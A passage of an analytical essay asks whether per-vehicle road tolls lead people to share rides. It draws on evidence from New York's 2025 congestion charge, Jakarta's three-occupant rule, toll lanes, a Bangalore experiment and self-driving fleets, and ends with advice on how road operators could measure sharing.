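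The same bound holds for whole networks, but the market needs an extra rule. Suppose all users send data through a narrow link and then a wide one. The wide link always has spare capacity, so if anyone pays for it, some user could pay less and still send as much. But if nobody pays, nobody gets any capacity on it. Johari and Tsitsiklis solved this by letting users request capacity for free on a link where nobody else pays. The capacity market solves it through market clearing, which makes edges with spare capacity free.

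The bound depends on capacity being fixed. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) found that up to about 34% of efficiency can be lost when the cost of a link rises with its traffic. Owners can also cause losses, since they may earn more when capacity is scarce. *A Contract and Balancing Mechanism for Sharing Capacity in a Communication Network* proposes a charging method that gives a provider no reason to increase congestion.

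These percentages do not apply to the capacity market, because their proofs require divisible flow and each user's benefit to depend only on that user's own allocation. The reason for the loss still applies in part, because a freight company or a large fleet of shared cars could hold back some of its vehicles to keep the toll down on the rest. An ordinary commuter takes up only one place among thousands and can hardly affect a posted toll.

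## Do tolls charged per vehicle make people share?

In the theory, a toll on each vehicle leads people to share because passengers can split it. Only field evidence can show whether real travellers respond this way. None of the schemes described here is the full market, with a price on every edge and travellers free to form any coalition, but each tests part of the idea.

### New York's congestion charge

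Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged vehicles that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. It charges cars once a day, at $9 between 5 am and 9 pm on weekdays or between 9 am and 9 pm on weekends, and $2.25 at other times. People who share a private car can split the charge. Taxi passengers instead pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subways and most of the buses, collects the toll. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone from January to October 2025 than would have without the toll. The baseline comes from October traffic counts in 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the season. The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) puts the reduction for the whole first year at 27 million vehicles, also 11%.

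Morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by 23% on average, and in the Holland Tunnel they rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles per hour. The gain inside the zone was smaller, and estimates of it differ. The MTA found that weekday speeds during charging hours were 4.0% higher than in 2024. In the Transportation Research Board webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, reported a gain of only 1% for taxi and app-based trips that stayed within the zone. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, a working paper that uses Google Maps data, puts the gain at 11%.

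The disagreement is probably due partly to different baselines. The working paper compares speeds with an estimate of what they would have been without the charge, while the other two compare them with the year before. If traffic was already getting slower, comparing with the year before understates the charge's effect on speeds. Bus speeds in the zone had fallen by 2.1% and then 1.5% in the two previous years.

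### Where the missing drivers went

Sharing rides would reduce the number of cars and speed up traffic, but so would taking the subway, travelling at another hour or staying at home.

Some drivers changed when they traveled. On weekdays the price rises from $2.25 to $9 at 5 am. In October 2025, the hour before 5 am was the only weekday hour with more entries than in 2023, and the two hours after 5 am had the largest reductions. The MTA saw this pattern in private cars but not in trucks or taxis.

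Many others seem to have taken public transport. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, used only data from before the charge began to forecast how many people would have travelled without it. Subway ridership was 6.04% above the forecast and bus ridership was 6.4% above it, about 31 million extra rides in total. Travel across the city by all modes of transport was about 2 million trips below the forecast. The researchers conclude that more people changed how they travelled than gave up their trips.

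That conclusion is plausible, but the method can't separate the effect of the charge from anything else that changed after January 2025. Subway trips into the zone had been growing since the pandemic, by 17% in 2023 and 2% in 2024, before growing 9% in 2025. The bus estimates are also hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report increases of 11.2% inside the zone and 8.0% outside it, but 6.4% overall, which cannot be an average of the two.

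It is also unclear how many people stopped coming to the zone altogether. Li and colleagues found that total travel there was nearly 10% below the forecast. But *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* found little effect on foot traffic or consumer spending, which would probably have fallen if a tenth of visitors had stopped coming.

None of these studies counted the people in each car. The MTA tracks vehicle entries, miles driven, speeds and transit ridership, but not occupancy. A regional planning council does count people entering the area on one autumn weekday each year. According to METRO Magazine's *Manhattan's Central Business District Travel Climbs to 6.3 Million Daily Trips*, about 785,000 people entered by private motor vehicle, including taxis and trucks, on that day in 2024, about 15,000 fewer than in 2023. The 2023 total of about 800,000 people in some 640,000 vehicles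 works out at roughly 1.25 people per vehicle before the charge. The council's director said the next edition would allow a comparison with the first year of charging.

### Is $9 enough to make people share?

Two commuters who split the $9 charge save $4.50 each per day, or $2.25 per journey if they share the ride both ways. The charge therefore gives them a reason to share only if each would put up with the detour, the waiting and the company for less than $2.25 a journey, after allowing for what they would save on fuel and parking.

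Most American commuters already pass up savings of that size. In slides on their 2018 paper, Ostrovsky and Schwarz assumed that fuel, maintenance and insurance cost 30 cents a mile. At that rate, two people who share a 15-mile drive save $2.25 each, the same as they would save by splitting New York's charge. Yet about three-quarters of commuters were driving to work alone. The charge adds to the saving on running costs, so it should persuade some people to share, but probably not many.

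New York is also an unusually difficult place to observe sharing, because a driver who switches to the subway avoids the whole $9 toll, instead of the half saved by splitting it with another person. More than 70% of the people who travel to the zone on a business day already use public transport. In a city with few trains, the same charge might lead to more sharing and less switching, or it might not change how people travel.

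### Shared rides in taxis and app-based cars

Uber and Lyft offer a cheaper ride to passengers who agree to travel with strangers. New York's charge differs from the theory for these rides, because passengers who book separately each pay the full $1.50 even if the app puts them in the same car. Two strangers who share a ride pay $3 between them, the same as if they had taken two cars.

App-based trips from the zone fell by about 6% in the first 14 weeks of 2025, compared with the same weeks of 2024 and with the rest of Manhattan, according to trip records from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. By the same comparison, requests for shared rides fell by 38%, and rides on which the app found a second passenger fell by 51%. The chance that a request led to a match therefore fell by about a fifth, as expected when fewer people are looking to share.

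The theory predicts a drop in demand for shared rides when passengers cannot split the charge, but a $1.50 fee seems too small to remove more than a third of it. Requests were also falling elsewhere in Manhattan in early 2025, and they had been growing slightly faster in the zone the year before, so other causes probably account for part of the drop.

The city's earlier surcharge, introduced in 2019 and still in force, is lower for shared rides. NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic* describes a study finding that this surcharge cut taxi and app-based trips in Manhattan by 11% but did not reduce congestion. Fewer rides do not necessarily mean less traffic, because the passengers may drive themselves or other vehicles may take the space.

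Total taxi and app-based trips to, from and within the zone rose by only 1.4% from January to September 2025. Yellow taxi trips rose by 17.3%, while Uber and Lyft trips fell by 4.5%. The lower fee for taxis may have contributed to the difference, but the MTA points out that yellow taxi trips began to grow in March 2024, partly because apps had started to send them passengers.

### Jakarta's three-person rule

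From 1992 to 2016, Jakarta tried to make people share rides by requiring private cars on the main roads of its business district to carry at least three people, including the driver, during rush hour. The city chose three because many car owners employ a driver.

On 29 March 2016 the governor announced that the rule would end in a week. Two days after the announcement, Hanna, Kreindler and Olken (2017) began collecting travel times from Google Maps every 20 minutes, day and night, for *Citywide Effects of High-Occupancy Vehicle Restrictions*. They therefore had only two or three working days of data from before the change, so they also used Google's predictions of typical traffic, which are based on a longer record. The two baselines agreed closely.

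| Time and road | Change in minutes per kilometre after the rule ended |
|---|---|
| Morning peak, restricted road | +39% to +45% |
| Evening peak, restricted road | +69% to +85% |
| 7 to 8 pm, same road, never restricted at that hour | +50% to +53% |
| Evening peak, two parallel roads that were never restricted | about +13% |

Average speeds on the restricted road fell from 28 to 20 kilometres per hour in the morning and from 21 to 12 in the evening. Traffic also got worse on the parallel roads, although drivers who had used them to avoid the rule could now return to the main road. Hanna and colleagues think this most likely happened because many more people drove to work and, once their cars were in the centre, used them at other hours too.

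This shows that a restriction on nearly empty cars can relieve a whole district, but not that it made people share. The former solo drivers might have been travelling three to a car, or by bus or motorcycle, or not at all, and we can't tell which from travel times. Average car occupancy in Jakarta fell from 1.96 in 1985 to 1.75 in 2000, even though the rule came into force in between. But the rule applied to only a few roads, and incomes were rising.

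The spillover into the evening also shows that the capacity market is simplified, because it treats each journey separately. A commuter who rides to work in someone else's car needs a ride home, so morning and evening seats are complements, and a higher evening toll could reduce demand for shared rides in the morning. The existence theorem does not cover such preferences.

### Hired passengers

Jakarta's drivers complied with the rule without carpooling by hiring passengers known as jockeys, who waited near the entrances to the restricted roads and rode along for about $1.20 each way. A mother with a small child could fill both empty seats. Police later found a gang that drugged children for begging, which drew attention to the infants who waited by the roadside with jockeys, and the governor then ended the rule.

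Hanna and colleagues argue that the rule still worked to some extent despite the jockeys, because hiring them made driving in more expensive and so kept some cars away. In effect, drivers were paying a small toll to the jockeys instead of the city. But the jockeys didn't need to go anywhere themselves, so they raised occupancy without increasing the number of people who got to work.

A toll charged per vehicle removes the reason to hire a jockey, because an extra passenger who pays nothing does not reduce what the driver pays. It also works without counting the people in each car. Occupancy rules and discounts for full cars lack both advantages because they depend on the number of occupants.

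### Lanes that are free for shared cars

American cities began reserving lanes for cars with several occupants in the 1970s. The main complaint, as Hanna and colleagues note, is that these lanes are often underused and leave less road for everyone else. A common remedy is the high-occupancy toll lane, which is free or discounted for shared cars and open to solo drivers who pay.

Such a lane gives people a stronger incentive to share than a toll on every vehicle. Suppose a solo driver pays $\tau$ to use the lane, and each person who shares loses $\Delta$. If every vehicle pays, two people share only when $\Delta < \tau/2$, as at the bottleneck. If shared cars travel free, each person saves the whole $\tau$, so they share when $\Delta < \tau$, as long as the time saved is also worth more than $\Delta$ to them.

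The stronger incentive can lead people to share even when the comfort they lose is worth more than the place they free. When two people in the lane decide to share, they free one place, worth $\tau$, and lose $2\Delta$ between them. With a toll of \$6 and a sharing disutility of \$4 each, they would give up \$8 of comfort to free a place worth \$6. A toll on every vehicle avoids this. But the ordinary lanes beside a toll lane are free and congested, so a pair who would otherwise have driven there also relieve those lanes, which may justify a discount.

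Zhang and co-authors analysed this choice with a game-theoretic model in a 2024 paper, which Ostrovsky and Schwarz cite for its review of the literature. In the model, travellers differ in how much they value time and how much they dislike sharing. They can pay to use the toll lane, share to use it free, or stay in the ordinary lanes. Zhang and co-authors fitted the model to data from Interstate 880 in California to choose the toll and the number of lanes. They assumed that people respond to the price as the model describes, so their work helps to design a lane but does not test that assumption.

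Some direct evidence suggests that the prospect of a faster lane attracts people to carpooling. In 2019, Maxime Cohen and colleagues sent different invitations to more than half a million users of the navigation app Waze, which ran a carpool service at the time. Users were much more likely to sign up when the invitation mentioned a carpool lane on their route, but signing up doesn't mean they went on to carpool regularly.

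### Bangalore and the limits of changing one's hours

Even if people do not share, a toll that varies over the day can spread their trips over more hours. Gabriel Kreindler, who also worked on the Jakarta study, tested this in a field experiment in Bangalore, where commuters faced charges that depended on when they drove. He used their responses to estimate how much they valued time and punctuality, then simulated charges for the whole city. Ostrovsky and Schwarz quote his 2024 conclusion that the results "suggest limited commuter welfare benefits from peak-spreading traffic policies."

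The main reason is that delay in Bangalore, as Kreindler found, rises steadily with traffic, without the sharp jump at capacity that the market model assumes. Moving a car from the peak to a quieter hour therefore saves other drivers less time than one might expect. In New York, by contrast, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* found that small reductions in traffic produced large gains in speed. How much a toll can achieve thus depends on local roads, whether or not people share.

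Ostrovsky and Schwarz reasonably see the Bangalore result as a reason to add carpooling to tolls. The experiment shows that tolls without sharing may do commuters little good, but it provides no evidence for the other half of their argument, that commuters would share.

### Finding a partner

The formula for sharing disutility treats the inconvenience of sharing as fixed in advance. In practice, much of it comes from having to find someone who lives nearby, works nearby and leaves at the same time, which depends on how many other people are looking. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Mini-Course on Market Design*, identifies this as a key difficulty for carpool platforms, which need a critical mass of users before they are reliable enough to use. The falling match rate in New York is an example of the same problem in reverse.

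Waze closed its carpool service in 2022, after the pandemic had changed commuting patterns, but the French company BlaBlaCar built a large business mainly on long trips between cities. The model may explain the difference. Walking to a meeting point takes about as long for a 10-kilometre journey as for a 400-kilometre one, but the longer journey has far more fuel and toll costs to split. Passengers can also book days ahead, so the platform does not have to find them a nearby driver at the same time every morning.

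If sharing becomes easier as more people do it, a small toll might produce almost no sharing while a larger one starts a market that then sustains itself. So even if people responded weakly to a $9 toll, a $15 toll might still have an effect. But there may be no tipping point at a price voters would accept.

### Flat charges, exempt vehicles and free roads

New York's charge is a crude version of an edge price. Car drivers pay the same amount throughout 16 hours of the weekday, however busy the road, except that they get a credit if they enter through certain tunnels that have their own tolls. Someone who drives two blocks pays as much as someone who circles all day.

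The charge also falls unevenly on different vehicles. In *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) point out that a commuter who drives pays once a day for two trips, while a taxi passenger pays for each trip. Under the long-term plan's $15 car charge, the commuter pays $7.50 a trip and the taxi passenger $1.25. They ask why a nurse who drives from Queens should pay six times as much as a business traveller in a taxi from the airport. The rates charged since 2025 are 40% lower for both, so the ratio is the same.

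The imbalance also limits how much the charge can reduce traffic. Private cars make up only about 35% of the traffic inside the zone, while taxis and app-based cars make up about 52%. Ostrovsky and Yang cite London, which exempts taxis. London had tripled its daily charge since 2003 but was still the most congested of 387 cities in one 2024 ranking. They propose charging commercial vehicles by the trip or the mile at busy times. State law prevents New York from charging private cars more than once a day for entering.

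At the TRB webinar, the policy analyst Charles Komanoff, who has modelled the scheme for years, proposed a charge closer to an edge price. Taxis would pay 15 cents and app-based cars 30 cents for every minute in the zone, in place of the existing surcharges. He estimates from his model that this would raise the speed gain from 4.3% to 6.4% without changing the revenue. If the city charged each car rather than each booking, strangers who shared a ride could split the charge, which they cannot do now.

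In New York, the estimated distance driven on the highways along both edges of Manhattan fell by about 4% in the first nine months of 2025, even though through traffic could still use them without paying the toll. Speeds also rose on many roads outside the zone. Removing car trips into the centre seems to ease traffic on the roads leading there too, just as the return of trips in Jakarta worsened it. A free road beside a tolled one still weakens the reason to share, since a driver can avoid the toll by accepting a slower trip.

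### Who can share and who has to stay away

The fairness of tolls to drivers with low incomes depends partly on whether sharing helps them as much as Ostrovsky and Schwarz expect. They also suggest that high tolls could bring the shared vans with hired drivers found in many poorer countries to rich ones. Ten passengers would each pay 90 cents of a $9 toll.

There is little evidence on whether per-vehicle tolls make people share. Li and colleagues found that neighbourhoods with larger Hispanic populations had bigger increases in bus and subway use and bigger reductions in total travel. They describe this pattern but do not attribute it to the charge. If the charge is the cause, some residents of these areas switched to public transport while others made fewer trips, a loss that average traffic speeds do not measure.

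### The case for self-driving fleets

Ostrovsky expects technology to remove most of these obstacles. In his 2026 lectures, he argues that self-driving cars make detours less of a nuisance and spare passengers from depending on an unreliable driver. Nobody has to be both first in and last out, as the driver of an ordinary carpool does. He thinks a self-driving fleet also solves the problem of critical mass, because a passenger who finds no partner still gets a ride.

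His cost figures support the claim that filling seats matters more than keeping cars in use. He assumes a $50,000 car that lasts 200,000 miles or 15 years, with running costs of 60 cents a mile. Driving it 80,000 miles a year instead of 15,000 lowers the total cost from 94 to 87 cents a mile. Putting a second person in the car lowers the cost per person from 94 to 47 cents.

Self-driving cars are already in public use. By July 2026, Ostrovsky had listed public services run by Waymo in 11 American areas, including the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Amazon's Zoox operated in Las Vegas, and Baidu's Apollo Go, WeRide and Pony.ai operated in several Chinese cities, with some service in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The list does not show whether passengers share these cars with strangers.

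The argument about critical mass is also only partly right, because a fleet guarantees a ride, but a shared ride still needs a second passenger going the same way at the same time. Phones have made that match easy to arrange for years, yet New Yorkers who already had the apps requested fewer shared rides in 2025. Removing the driver may make some people less willing to share, since it leaves them alone with a stranger. Without a toll, more comfortable cars may lengthen the queue, as in the bottleneck model.

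### What an operator should measure

To find out whether a price makes people share, a road operator has to count people as well as vehicles. But the average number of people per vehicle can rise even if nobody new shares, because solo drivers may leave the road while existing carpools stay.

This could easily mislead, as New York's figures show. The table shows two ways of removing 11% of the vehicles from the rough totals for a weekday in 2023.

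| | People | Vehicles | People per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | 800,000 | 640,000 | 1.25 |
| 70,000 solo drivers stop coming by car | 730,000 | 570,000 | 1.28 |
| Everyone still comes by car, but more of them share | 800,000 | 570,000 | 1.40 |

An increase from 1.25 to 1.28 would therefore be evidence of deterrence, although it could be mistaken for a success for carpooling. The number of vehicles with two or more travellers is a better measure of sharing. It stays the same in the second row and has to rise in the third.

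The operator should count each type of vehicle separately and leave out paid drivers, because a taxi with one passenger would otherwise be counted as two people sharing. This could matter a great deal in New York, where taxis and app-based cars made up 27.5% of weekday entries before the charge and 33.8% after it, though the earlier count probably missed some of them. Surveys could then establish how many people in shared cars are new partners, how many are families who always travelled together, and whether people sharing a car split the toll.

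Hourly counts of people arriving by all means of transport would show whether those who stopped travelling by car still made the trip. The comparison also needs a credible baseline. Schmidt noted that, for the first year, the MTA published an estimate of traffic without the charge, but then stopped maintaining it. One weekday count each autumn also provides little data for detecting a change of a tenth of a person per vehicle.

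An operator can learn more by varying the price. A city could charge shared app-based rides once per car in randomly chosen weeks and once per booking in others, then compare the number of matches. New York's charge is also scheduled to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which will raise what two commuters save by sharing from $2.25 a journey to $3 and then $3.75. If vehicle entries fall after each increase but the number of shared cars does not rise, the charge is deterring car travel without getting more people to share.
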